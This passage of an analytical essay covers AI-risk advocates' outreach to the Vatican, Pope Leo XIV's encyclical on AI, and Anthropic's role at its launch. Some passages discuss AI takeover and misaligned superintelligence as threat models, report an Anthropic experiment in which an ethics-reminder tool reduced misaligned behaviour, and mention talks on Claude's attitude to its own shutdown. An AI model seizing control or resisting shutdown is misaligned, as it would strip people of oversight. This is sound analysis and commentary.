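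The case for recruitment rests more on what the institute asks for. The September 2025 appeal to the pope, the October statement and the March 2026 declaration all included, in slightly different wording, a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree and the public consents. Tegmark helped to draft the first, and his institute organised the other two. The call for proposals then offered the appeal as a model. A religious group that welcomed superintelligence, or thought Christians should help to build it sooner, would have had little chance of a grant, so the funded projects cannot show what believers in general think.

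When IST and AI and Faith announced their courses, they wrote that they would ground AI ethics in religious values "to promote understanding and adoption". This raises a similar doubt, because it could mean that the ethics came first and that scripture would make it easier to accept. The finished courses count against that reading because they leave the practical conclusions to the participants.

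The institute's programme serves its argument about representation least well. The institute invited "detailed surveying and polling of religious opinion on AI" in its call for proposals, but none of the sixteen summaries mentions a survey. Most describe teaching leaders or congregations, or producing guidance for them.

The institute's polling of the general public doesn't fill the gap either. In the national US poll it released with the superintelligence statement, 64% of respondents opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who did not choose the status quo, including people who may have wanted only slightly more regulation.

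So far the institute has let believers choose many of their own concerns, but its main policy demand has come from AI risk advocates. The institute's tolerance for disagreement will be better tested when its grantees publish their red lines. If a grantee rejected the prohibition on superintelligence, or decided that another use of AI was worse, the institute would have to decide whether to fund a second year.

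## The encyclical Magnifica Humanitas

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), the first encyclical of his papacy, on 15 May 2026 and presented it at the Vatican ten days later. The encyclical, about 42,000 words long, discusses how to safeguard the human person in the age of AI. It carries more authority than anything the Church had previously issued on AI.

Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical on the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Notes on Pope Leo XIV’s encyclical on AI*, quotes a Vatican News report of the pope's first formal meeting with the cardinals, in May 2025. He told them he had chosen his name mainly because Leo XIII had addressed the social question during the first great industrial revolution, and that the Church now faced another. He returned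 to the comparison when he presented the encyclical, calling the present technological revolution an "epochal turning point", according to Bordoni, in *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI*.

The comparison with 1891 explains much of what the encyclical includes and omits. Leo XIII accepted industry and defended private property, but he insisted that employers owed workers a living wage and that workers could form associations. Leo XIV similarly writes that technology is not in itself "a force antagonistic to humanity", and he is mostly concerned with who controls it and who loses by it. The comparison leaves no obvious place for the fear that AI will acquire aims of its own, because nobody feared that steam engines would.

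### Babel and private power

Leo contrasts the building of Babel with a city that people build with God. In the Book of Genesis, people who share one language start to build a city with a tower that will reach heaven, and God stops them by confusing their speech. For Leo, the story shows the limits of a project that grows out of self-affirmation, gives up human dignity for efficiency and "aspires to reach heaven without God's blessing".

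He warns against a "Babel syndrome", in which people worship profit at the expense of the weak and accept "a uniformity that neutralizes differences". They also pretend that a single language, possibly a digital one, can turn everything about a person into "data and performance". An employer that judged its staff only by a productivity score would be making this mistake, since even an accurate score could leave out most of what matters about them.

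In Genesis, the builders of the tower of Babel go wrong in their motives and in what they sacrifice along the way, so the project would be a mistake even if the tower were completely safe. Readers worried about superintelligence may see the tower as an image of AGI, and the warning does resemble Tegmark's about a "digital god", but the tower in Genesis never harms its builders.

The modern form of this mistake is the technocratic paradigm, the mentality Francis had criticised for putting efficiency first. Leo argues that the pursuit of power and efficiency drives AI development at the expense of human dignity, and he is particularly concerned that so much of the power is in private hands. He repeats the sentence "Never has humanity had such power over itself", which Francis wrote in *Laudato Si'* in 2015, before ChatGPT existed. PauseAI, which campaigns to pause work on the most powerful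 systems, quotes it in *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo* and takes it to mean that Leo considers AI qualitatively different from earlier technologies. But Francis's passage also covered nuclear energy and biotechnology, and the sentence describes power that people hold over people, rather than power that machines might hold over them.

Leo writes that companies may not systematically sacrifice jobs for higher profits, because "the human person is an end, not a means". He imagines a technically advanced society that can employ only a small fraction of its people, with the rest condemned to "forced inactivity". He calls for bold decisions to prevent this, and for protection and retraining for workers whose jobs are at risk.

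In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Leo never properly asks whether wage labour should remain the basis of society once technology could free people from it. He finds Leo's implied answer, that it should, oversimplified and superficial. Leo's phrase "forced inactivity" suggests part of a reply. If work gives people a role among others as well as an income, a monthly payment to everyone would relieve poverty but not inactivity. But this reply assumes that people without jobs would have nothing worthwhile to do, which many retired people would dispute.

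Leo does not mention AGI, but the passage is also relevant to it, because a machine that could do almost any cognitive job could leave most people without paid work. He takes that possibility seriously and treats it as a problem of justice between people.

### Machines, persons and responsibility

In paragraphs 97 and 104, Leo argues that AI is not morally neutral, a stronger claim than the familiar one that a tool is good or bad depending on how people use it. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, has to rank them by some criterion, and whoever chose that criterion made a moral decision before any employer installed the product. Leo's claim also means that a company can't clear itself of blame just by showing that customers misused its system.

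Paragraph 98 is the most technical passage, and it surprised some AI risk advocates. Leo writes that current AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built", because developers do not design every detail but create a framework in which the intelligence "grows". This fairly describes how companies make large models. Programmers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model performs well, but nobody chooses the settings one by one or fully understands the result.

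On LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, a reader commenting on the copy of *RTMH* thought the Vatican had taken the metaphor from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and regretted that nothing else in the book had made an impression on the pope. The 2025 book, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. But the metaphor is common among AI researchers, and Christopher Olah of Anthropic, who joined Leo at the presentation, has used it for years. Paragraph 98 is therefore poor evidence that anyone in the Vatican had read the book.

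More importantly, the two texts use the idea very differently. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because AI systems are grown, their makers cannot be sure what the systems will want. Leo goes straight on, in paragraph 99, to argue that machines are not persons and that, however well they perform, they do not have intelligence in the human sense. UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) singles out this last point for praise. *Antiqua et Nova* had already made the case at length. Leo's denial covers at least the systems that exist now. He returns to inner life and moral status several times, and some effective altruists who study whether AI could be conscious paid more attention to these passages than to those on war or work.

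As with *Antiqua et Nova*, someone can accept everything in paragraph 99 and still fear what a machine might do. The paragraph therefore does not rebut the book's argument, though it may have made the argument seem less relevant to Leo.

In paragraphs 105 and 107, Leo argues that because machines are not persons, people must answer for what machines do, and he asks for "robust legal frameworks" and "independent oversight" to ensure this. Responsibility is harder to assign when systems are cultivated, as he describes them. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends a fatal dose of a drug for a reason that nobody foresaw. Its developers could truthfully say that they had not designed that behaviour. On Leo's principles this would be a weak excuse, since they chose to release a system whose behaviour they could not fully predict. The same reasoning could support a rule against releasing such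 systems when a mistake would be disastrous, which is close to what many AI risk advocates want.

Leo also criticises transhumanism, as the Vatican had in *Antiqua et Nova*, though with some nuance. His main reason is his view of human dignity. According to *RTMH*, a point-by-point summary of the encyclical by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi), Leo teaches that people do not have to earn or justify their worth, that their dignity is infinite, and that society cannot value those who produce more above those who produce less. If so, a brain implant might make someone cleverer but could not make them worth more. This reasoning allows for medicine, because a doctor who restores a patient's sight is not claiming to have improved on humanity.

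The criticism applies to some of the people who wanted the pope's help. Several of the philosophers and futurists who first wrote about existential risk were also transhumanists. Levin's employer, Ray Kurzweil, is probably the best-known advocate of merging humans with machines.

### Whose morality

One of Leo's arguments applies directly to AI safety research. He warns that whoever controls AI will build a particular moral outlook into it, and that users will then depend on this outlook as "invisible infrastructure". He concludes that "a more moral AI" is not enough if only a few people decide what its morality is.

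Suppose a company writes a set of principles for its chatbot, trains it to follow them and confirms that it does. A woman then asks the chatbot whether she should give up her job to look after her father. The answer is kind and sensible, but it depends on how much weight the chatbot gives to her career and to her duty as a daughter, which the company's training influenced. Millions of people with similar questions get answers with the same leaning, which none of them voted on and few will notice. Leo could object to this even if he agreed with the company's principles.

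The objection separates the technical problem of making a system reliably do what somebody intends from the political problem of whose intentions it should follow. Researchers often discuss the two together as alignment, but Leo is writing about the political problem. Solving the technical problem would not satisfy him and could make the political one worse, because a perfectly obedient system gives whoever commands it more power than an unreliable one does.

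Technical alignment work is still useful. Leo writes that a more moral AI is "not enough", which allows that it may be better than a less moral one. And if nobody can control what a system does, it hardly matters whether a few people or a whole nation chose its values.

Leo seems to want many more people to have a say. Companies could publish the principles they train their systems on and let outsiders criticise them, or a public body could set some of the limits. Leo also asks readers to apply subsidiarity, a principle of Catholic social teaching that leaves decisions to the smallest or most local body that can handle them properly. For AI, this might mean that a school or diocese could adjust a system's values for its own use, within limits set by law.

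Giving more people a say in the values of AI systems would answer Leo's complaint that a few people decide them, but it would not guarantee a morality he could accept. Catholics do not believe that a moral claim becomes true because most people accept it. Leo reaffirms in the encyclical that abortion and euthanasia are gravely wrong, and an AI system whose values came from opinion surveys in Europe or North America would probably not treat them that way. He may still prefer public argument, in which the Church has a voice, to a company's private decisions.

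### What it means to disarm AI

News reports focused on the word "disarm". In paragraph 110, Leo argues that "merely regulating it is insufficient; it must be disarmed", and explains that "to disarm does not mean rejecting technology, but preventing it from dominating humanity".

The metaphor of disarming AI comes from arms control, and it makes most sense as a comment on the race to build AI, whose participants Leo describes as pursuing "geopolitical or commercial dominance". To disarm AI would be to stop people from using it to dominate others. Regulation can leave that race running. Two countries could agree on safety standards for their missiles and still build as many as they could afford. Likewise, AI companies could obey every rule on privacy and transparency while competing for a position from which they could dictate terms to everyone else.

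In Bordoni's report of his address, Leo warns against technologies that foster "domination, exclusion and war", which supports this reading. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, a Catholic News Service report, uses "disarm" more broadly, saying that Leo wants governments and technology leaders to act before AI weakens human relationships, critical thinking and peace. On that account, the call to disarm AI may apply as much to a chatbot that makes a lonely teenager dependent on it as to a drone.

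Leo's definition gives disarmament a purpose but does not specify how governments should achieve it. A ban on superintelligence, the breakup of the largest technology companies, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing to keep AI out of nuclear command could all count as disarming AI. Some of these measures would conflict, and people who favor opposing policies could both quote paragraph 110. Those who worry mainly about concentrated power may want companies to publish their models so that anyone can run them. Many AI risk advocates think this would be reckless with the most capable models, because nobody could recall them, and would prefer a small number of closely supervised developers.

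Leo is more specific about real weapons. In paragraphs 198 to 200, he insists that human beings must remain responsible for the use of weapons and may not entrust lethal decisions to AI. The Holy See already held this position, but until May 2026 it had set it out in speeches, diplomatic statements and a doctrinal note. The position now has the authority of an encyclical, so a Catholic defence minister would find it harder to dismiss as one pope's remark at a summit.

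This rule against delegation also applies to some catastrophic risks. A general who allowed software to decide on a nuclear launch would break it. The rule would also cover part of the gradual handover of decisions that William Jones feared. It does not help with a system that takes control without permission, because nobody has delegated anything.

### What AI risk advocates looked for

Leo does not discuss AGI, superintelligence, or the possibility that an AI system with the wrong goals might cause human extinction, which is the central fear of many of the people who had lobbied him. He mentions nuclear war but not engineered pathogens, which Levin had recommended to Catholics as the catastrophic scenario that needed the least speculation.

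The encyclical addresses their concern about losing control only in words they would have to interpret. PauseAI used the phrase "dominating humanity" in the line beneath its headline, where it sounds like a warning about a machine takeover. The grammar allows this reading, since Leo writes that technology must not dominate, but he probably means that people could use technology to dominate other people. The passage is about a race between companies and states, and elsewhere he complains about "those who control AI", which assumes that somebody does.

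Paragraph 98 gives the advocates more support. In it, Pope Leo writes that developers do not design the details of their systems, and if so, they cannot be certain what those systems will do. He also expresses alarm at the "remarkable pace" of technological development, which he contrasts with the slower development of the norms, safeguards and institutions that could govern its effects.

The passage on speed is probably the most useful to campaigners. Leo calls for a more active politics that is "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". He does not specify which things or by how much, so a government could respond by delaying the use of AI in schools and courts, where its effects on people are most direct, without slowing the training of new models. Still, he treats the pace of technology as something politicians should be able to control. Companies often argue that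 a slowdown is impossible because their rivals would continue, but a Catholic who agrees with the encyclical has a reason not to accept that argument.

An advocate could combine these passages into a respectable argument that politics should slow companies down, because they are growing systems they did not design in detail, in a race for dominance that is moving faster than institutions can build safeguards. Every step is in the encyclical, and none requires a forecast of when AGI will arrive. This is a better argument for the advocates than one that treats "dominating humanity" as a secret reference to superintelligence.

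The argument against this reading is that the Vatican already knew a good deal about the subject. Two earlier Vatican documents had discussed AGI, and Tegmark and Levin had both taken their case to Rome. The omission was probably deliberate, since a document of 42,000 words can hardly have lacked space.

Leo could have had several reasons for this choice. He may think the danger isn't real. He may think it is possible but too uncertain for an encyclical, which is meant to last. Or he may have decided that warnings about extinction would distract readers from the workers and children being harmed now. Only the first reason would mean that he rejects the advocates' forecast, and nothing in the encyclical commits him to it.

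Some of their critics saw the omission as a merit. The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots* praises Leo for writing without "apocalyptic doomerism" or utopian promises. The UnHerd article, despite its title, opens by welcoming a text that the AI industry has not framed. It borrows the technology scholar Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for dire warnings that work as publicity, such as an executive's confession that his product may create a robot dictatorship. A pope who repeated such warnings would risk adding to the publicity.

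Criti-hype is a good reason to be suspicious of executives, but it does not justify ignoring the danger. A warning can be correct even when it is convenient for a company, and some of the people who give such warnings, including Yoshua Bengio, do not sell chatbots.

### Welcome and disappointment

PauseAI, which is active in fifteen countries, was the most enthusiastic of the campaigners. It wrote that Leo had called on AI chief executives to end their race. It also thought that choosing AI as the subject of his first encyclical suggested he considered it the most pressing issue of the time. The group asked its readers to sign the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence and to write to their politicians demanding a pause. Leo had asked for neither, though a hurried reader could easily have thought he had.

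PauseAI relied less on the pope's moral authority than one might expect. It described his unease as a reflection of public opinion and said its own campaign was grounded in "collective legitimacy", meaning the legitimacy of organised citizens. On this account, politicians act when voters threaten to punish them, so an encyclical can help recruit those voters but cannot replace them.

On the day the encyclical was presented, Levin published a guide for readers who might struggle with its length and theology. He called it "world-historic" and an invitation to worldwide engagement on questions that he believes will decide the future of humankind. His welcome was generous, given that Leo had left out Levin's main subject. It was also sensible, because Levin still hoped for a consultation on AGI and then another encyclical, and he would need support in Rome to get either.

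Mowshowitz was very happy that the pope took AI seriously, but he found "flaws and central errors" in the text. Haggstrom was willing to overlook what he considered Leo's shallow treatment of work for the sake of an alliance against large technology companies and "reckless accelerationists". He called the omission of misaligned superintelligence the worse flaw, although he added that much of the academic literature on AI ethics has the same gap. Advocates could take a similar position, supporting Leo on corporate power and on slowing down while continuing to argue with him about extinction.

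Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* was more critical. Leo writes that new technologies such as AI require "a new spiritual, ethical and political framework", and the article concludes that he fell short of providing one. It suggests that the head of an AI company would be fairly comfortable with a lecture on data sovereignty and water consumption. This slightly underrates the encyclical, which also calls for independent oversight and a politics able to slow development. Those measures would constrain such a company much more than a promise to use less water, though only once a government imposed them.

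Transformer also argues that the Vatican had done better in January 2025, when *Antiqua et Nova* discussed AGI and catastrophic risk. The comparison is fair, but it gives the earlier document too much credit, because its only warning about existential risk concerned weapons. The encyclical does not revoke those passages, but under the rules in *Donum Veritatis* a teaching gains weight when the Church repeats it, and Leo passed up the best opportunity to repeat this one.

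A LessWrong reader offered a theological explanation for the silence. Christians expect history to end with Christ's return, the reader reasoned, and a nuclear war could perhaps fit into that story, but an AI takeover could not. *Antiqua et Nova*, issued by Vatican dicasteries, counts against this explanation because it takes the fear seriously without trying to reconcile it with the Second Coming.

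## Anthropic and other AI companies at the Vatican

Leo XIV became the first pope to present an encyclical in person when he introduced *Magnifica Humanitas*. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was among the speakers alongside him. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was worth around $900 billion at the time. No AI risk advocate had obtained anything so public from the pope.

AI risk advocates and AI companies both sought moral legitimacy in Rome. The advocates wanted it for their claim that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that somebody must slow or stop it. The companies wanted it for themselves, because a firm that develops a dangerous technology needs people to believe it is fit to do so. Legitimacy for a company is closer to what Suchman had in mind, since he was writing about organisations, and it is easier to get. A company benefits from being seen with the pope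 almost whatever he says, whereas the advocates needed him to say something specific. Anthropic has something in common with both groups, because it sells advanced AI and also warns about its dangers more than most AI companies do.

### Olah's speech and the pope's answer

Olah opened by conceding that every leading AI company, "including Anthropic", works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing" (Olah, 2026, *Address by Christopher Olah*, Vatican transcript). He listed the need to stay commercially viable and at the front of research, geopolitical pressure, and pride and ambition. He said these incentives would always influence people in the companies, however sincere they were, so he wanted outsiders to watch closely and say hard things.

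Technology executives rarely talk like this in public, but the idea was not new at Anthropic. Wagman (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". The concession also supports a stronger conclusion than the one Olah drew. If incentives can sway even sincere people, the obvious remedy is a law with penalties, which is roughly what Leo asks for in the encyclical. Olah asked for "informed critics" and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". He included governments among those who should push events in a better direction, but he did not propose any law. (Anthropic has supported some regulation elsewhere, including national standards for transparency and testing.)

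Olah then named three questions on which he thought the Church's voice was most needed. The first was the duty to the global poor, because AI might displace human labour on a very large scale, a handful of wealthy countries do most of the development, and nobody has a mechanism for sharing the gains worldwide. The second was what a flourishing life would look like for people and families once AI models are everywhere. The third was the nature of the models. Olah leads a team that studies what happens inside them, and he said it had found states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief. He did not know what this meant and asked for "ongoing discernment".

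Olah did not mention extinction, superintelligence or losing control of AI. The word "safety" does not appear in the Vatican's transcript either, although in the company's version, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical*, he asks for outsiders who "insist on safety". Neither the pope nor the industry's most safety-minded company raised the danger that had sent Tegmark and Levin to Rome, which could have disappointed advocates in the audience.

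Leo's reply was warm but committed him to very little. In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) thanked Olah for coming and said, "I accept your invitation to walk together". He called it a sign of hope that they could listen to one another "with our differences", but did not say what those differences were. He said the Church had no technical answers and did not want to displace the experts. But he also spoke of algorithms that deny people healthcare and jobs on the basis of prejudiced data, and of "increasingly autonomous weapons systems practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively". He conceded nothing about the nature of the models, saying that no machine can replace a person's freedom, inner life and "vocation to love and worship".

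This last point was probably one of the unnamed differences. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Olah read an advance copy, was alarmed by Leo's position against AI consciousness and proposed withdrawing Anthropic from the event. According to the report, he decided to go because he felt responsible for voicing his concerns. Hale's critical commentary on the same report, *NYT: Anthropic Nearly Walked Out on Pope Leo XIV's AI Encyclical* (2026), adds that Olah and his team privately lobbied the pope's advisers to take machine consciousness seriously, but that the pope "did not move". However, Leo had signed the text on 15 May, so if Olah saw it only days before the launch, as Hale says, little could still be changed.

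According to Hale's summary of the Times report, Vatican officials approached Anthropic because it seemed to put ethics first. Cardinal Michael Czerny asked Amodei, who declined, so the choice of Olah was partly accidental. A senior Vatican source told National Catholic Reporter (2026), "we haven't usually invited someone from the outside", and said the invitation showed how much the Church wanted to take part in such dialogues.

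### What the religious advisers contributed

Anthropic already knew several of the Vatican's advisers. In January 2026 it published a "constitution" for Claude, which sets out in about 29,000 words the character and values the company hopes to train into the model. The acknowledgements list seventeen outside commenters, three of whom are Catholics: Bishop Paul Tighe, who helped write *Antiqua et Nova*; Brendan McGuire, the Silicon Valley priest; and Brian Patrick Green, who teaches technology ethics at Santa Clara University. The list also includes Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and several researchers who work on catastrophic AI risk.

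Anthropic says outside input improved the constitution "immensely" but does not say what any commenter suggested or which passages changed. Green told National Catholic Reporter that the constitution takes "very much a virtue ethics perspective". Virtue ethics emphasizes good character more than rules or outcomes. Anthropic trains Claude to identify as a good decision-maker and hopes that good decisions will follow. Anyone with a Catholic education would recognize this approach, but the similarity does not show that Catholic commenters contributed it.

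Meetings with larger groups followed. The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026) describes a two-day summit in late March, when about fifteen Christians from churches, universities and business visited Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. They discussed how Claude should answer people who were grieving or at risk of harming themselves, what attitude it should have to its own shutdown, and whether it could be called a "child of God". Some had wondered whether the company was looking for political allies, but all four participants who spoke to the Post came away believing that it sincerely wanted advice. A meeting in late April brought in Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Latter-day Saints and Greek Orthodox Christians, according to Scientific American.

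The clearest result so far appears in Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), published six days before the encyclical's launch. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation had talked about how a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often called it just before taking a consequential action. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests.

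Anthropic does not yet know how much of this improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. It could find out by comparing the tool with one that pauses Claude for just as long but returns something irrelevant. Either way, the religious contribution looks slight. The scholars made an observation about mentors that a secular psychologist might also have made, and Anthropic's staff turned it into an experiment.

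It is hard to know what else the advisers achieved, because much of what they discussed is confidential. The New York Times' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026) reports that Anthropic brought in dozens of religious scholars from around the world, had them sign nondisclosure agreements and insisted that key parts of many conversations stay secret. One participant told Scientific American that everyone at his meeting was keen to listen, but that it was unclear what to do afterwards with what they had heard.

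### The dispute with the Pentagon

When Olah went to Rome, Anthropic was suing the US government. The company had objected to the use of its technology for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In response, President Trump cancelled a $200 million Pentagon contract and declared the company a "supply chain risk", which stopped federal agencies from working with it. Fourteen Catholic theologians and scholars, including Green, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, calling it "a responsible and moral corporate citizen".

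The dispute made Anthropic look like a natural ally for the Holy See, which had spent more than a decade arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons. But their reasons differed. Green pointed out that Anthropic had not ruled out such weapons and had said only that today's technology is too unreliable for them. More reliable technology would remove that objection, but the Holy See would still oppose the weapons.

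Claude's constitution also became part of the dispute. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under-secretary for research, complained to CNBC about a company's policy preferences being "baked into the model through its constitution". Leo's encyclical makes a somewhat similar complaint, warning against a few people deciding what morality an AI system will have. Both men objected to a private company having that power, but Michael wanted weapons that would serve American forces without such scruples, which was not Leo's aim.

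### How the other companies approached Rome

Silicon Valley's interest in the Vatican long predated the encyclical. Brookings reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk sought audiences with Pope Francis. In June 2025, executives from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta attended a conference on AI in Rome, according to Quartz's *The Pope has a message for AI executives*.

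The best-known approach took place on 29 April 2026, about two weeks before Leo signed the encyclical. Fortune (2026), crediting Politico, describes it as an hour-long "lobbying push" by executives from Amazon, Google and Meta. But in Politico's original report, *Silicon Valley Takes Its AI Pitch to Pope Leo*, Océane Herrero used the phrase "quiet lobbying push" for a series of meetings over several months, which she pieced together from seven interviews. She reports that the 29 April talks took place at the French embassy to the Holy See and lasted much longer than an hour.

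According to Herrero, the companies sent public policy staff responsible for France, Italy and southern Europe, not the people who decide what the companies build. They met Paolo Ruffini, the Vatican's head of communications, and Sarah El Haïry, the French government's high commissioner for children. The meeting was about child protection, but the discussion soon widened to how constant access to AI affects human relationships. One participant said some of the company representatives seemed personally invested, while others stayed closer to their talking points. The meeting was at least partly an exercise in French diplomacy, since the participants afterwards sent a summary to the French minister for AI to inform discussions at the G7.

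The French priest Éric Salobir again acted as go-between. He chairs the executive committee of the Human Technology Foundation, which promotes ethical reflection on technology and whose members include Google, Palantir and Qualcomm. In 2024 he and the French embassy helped set up a forum where technology companies and Vatican officials could talk privately.

OpenAI had its own chance to engage the Vatican in early May, when the US embassy to the Holy See hosted events on AI and work. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who manages OpenAI's relations with governments, discussed the future of workers with Tighe. Noam Yuchtman, an economist who spoke at one of the embassy's events, said the outreach was partly meant to show the Vatican that there are "individuals and companies with an ethical approach to AI".

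None of this proves that the companies changed the encyclical. Vatican officials would not say who had contributed to it, and a meeting in late April left little time to change so long a text. If the companies hoped to soften Leo's criticism of private power, they had little success, though they may have done better at staying on good terms with officials who will write the next document.

### The charge of "Vatican-washing"

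Critics had accused the companies that signed the Rome Call of ethics washing, and "Vatican-washing" is the religious version of that accusation. Those companies had at least made a vague promise. Anthropic had never signed the Call, and its co-founder appeared beside the pope without committing the company to anything.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI, made the charge most forcefully. In posts collected by PulseAugur's *Timnit Gebru criticizes Anthropic's Vatican partnership*, she wrote that the Vatican had partnered with Anthropic when it could have demanded that the company stop taking data, exploiting workers, damaging the environment and misleading people about its products. She compared this to partnering with the Sacklers, the family behind the opioid OxyContin, to discuss the damage the drug had done. Her point was that people who profit from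 a harm should not help set the terms for discussing it.

Polidoro (2026) argues in *Why the Vatican Invited Anthropic to the Pope’s AI Encyclical Presentation* that a relationship with the Vatican has enormous reputational value for Anthropic, because its image as the ethical AI company is part of what it sells. The timing added to that value, since Anthropic was in court against the US government and preparing to sell shares to the public.

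Gebru's complaint also raises the question of who was missing. Leo told the audience that he had "heard the silence of those who have no voice when decisions are made". Olah had a place on the platform among cardinals and theologians. In 2025 Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it illegally downloaded nearly half a million books to train its models. A writer of one of those books, or a worker who labels data for AI companies, could have told the audience about parts of the industry that a co-founder was unlikely to mention.

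For the Church, the main risk is to its independence. Tighe and McGuire advise the Holy See on AI and also commented on Claude's constitution, so either would be awkwardly placed if the Vatican wanted a critical assessment of it. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 17*, suspects that Anthropic's influence went further, and subtitles his article "Anthropic Wrote the Papal Encyclical". His evidence is that Leo describes AI systems as "cultivated" and their internal workings as unknown, in terms close to Olah's research. Somebody in the Vatican may well have listened to Anthropic on how models work. But on consciousness, which mattered enough to Olah that he considered staying away, Leo says the opposite of what Olah wanted in the encyclical.

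Other critics object to the meetings themselves. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told the Associated Press that talk of ethical AI assumes companies will build these systems, when people should first ask "whether we want to be building these things at all" (the report ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*). Olah's speech is open to this objection because he said that people of many faiths shared the conviction that "if this technology is coming, it must go well", which leaves out anyone who thinks it should not come. Gebru mocks effective altruists for worshipping AGI, and her supporters seldom side with people who fear extinction, but on this point they ask the same question as William Jones, who wanted Christians to consider whether anyone should create superintelligence.

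The Vatican's defenders reply that Leo criticised the industry in person. Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026) note in *Pope Leo called AI an ‘instrument of domination, exclusion and death’* that he repeatedly attacked the concentration of power in private companies while one of them was represented in the room. His warning that "a more moral AI" is not enough applies to Anthropic more than to any of its competitors, because Anthropic's constitution is meant to produce a more moral AI. This is a good answer to the claim that the Church sold its silence, but a weaker one to the claim that Anthropic benefited, since many more people will have seen the photograph of the handshake than will read the encyclical.

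Brian Boyd, who works with American religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, likened the invitation to a pope's audience with a head of state, which recognises importance without endorsing conduct. Heads of state do value such audiences, though, often for the photographs. Boyd's view carries some weight because his employer wants to prohibit the superintelligence that AI companies are trying to build, and he had said earlier that month that the companies' courtship of religion had "some aspect of PR to it".

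McGuire defended the relationship as a duty. He said technology leaders had seen something in their work that worried or even frightened them and had asked for partnership, and that refusing would be "morally reprehensible". He also said the Church had to act now if it wanted any influence. *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think* (Camosy, 2026) similarly argues that many people at AI companies share the Church's view of humanity. Several of the warmest defenders had already advised Anthropic or attended its meetings. They know the company better than Gebru does, but also have more reason to believe that talking to it is worthwhile.

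Anthropic's best defence is that Olah invited people to tell the companies when they were failing, so critics such as Gebru are doing what he asked. The nondisclosure agreements make that invitation less convincing. Some participants have spoken freely to reporters, so the agreements evidently do not cover everything. But a theologian who learns something troubling in a confidential session can raise it with Anthropic and may be unable to tell her bishop, a legislator or the public.

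## Scientists' meetings and papal statements after the encyclical

Olah shared a platform with the pope in May 2026, but the scientists who had asked Leo to warn about AGI had no comparable opportunity. Over the next five months they gained much more access to him. The Vatican hosted Nobel laureates and AI researchers at Castel Gandolfo, Leo defended experts who warn of catastrophe, and one of his academies organised a meeting with the Future of Life Institute. How much of their case he accepted is less clear, because he went further in answering a journalist than in his prepared speeches.

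### The commission and the UN panel

The Vatican's new commission on AI first met on 17 June. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026) lists its seven members: the dicasteries for doctrine, culture and education, communication, and human development, and the pontifical academies for Life, of Sciences and of Social Sciences. The human development dicastery coordinates the commission for its first year, under Cardinal Michael Czerny, who had invited Amodei to the encyclical's launch. In his opening remarks, Czerny pointed to the unprecedented pace of AI's development and the Church's growing dialogue with the technology sector.

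The members broadly agreed that the commission should help Vatican bodies share information about AI and be a point of reference for the many initiatives in the field. Its first steps could include listing existing projects and writing guidelines for the Holy See's own use of AI. These are useful administrative steps, but they fall far short of the scientific inquiry into AGI that John-Clark Levin had asked for. The Secretariat of State, which must clear any Vatican statement on international affairs, is not one of the commission's seven members. Even if advocates persuaded the whole commission, they would still have to persuade the Secretariat before the Vatican could call for a treaty on superintelligence.

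Separately, on 19 June, the Holy See's delegation in New York spoke at a UN session with the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Bengio had helped draft the September 2025 appeal to Leo, but at the UN he represented the panel. The Holy See (2026) quoted the encyclical's point that new technologies are not yet fully predictable, which makes their long-term effects hard to assess. It therefore welcomed the panel's task of producing evidence-based assessments. It called a rigorous study of AI's risks and opportunities "an act of responsibility" and said this should not be seen as an obstacle to progress.

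The UN panel could do part of the job Levin had in mind for a consultation on AGI, and the Holy See has now endorsed the panel's mission. If the panel reported that loss of control was a serious danger, Leo could cite it without resting the Church's authority on his own forecast. But the Holy See did not ask the panel to study AGI, and its statement does not mention extinction. Most of the rest of the statement repeats the encyclical's argument that technology is never neutral.

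The panel was due to present its first annual report in July at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. That month the Holy See again stressed the importance of international cooperation on AI, according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI*.

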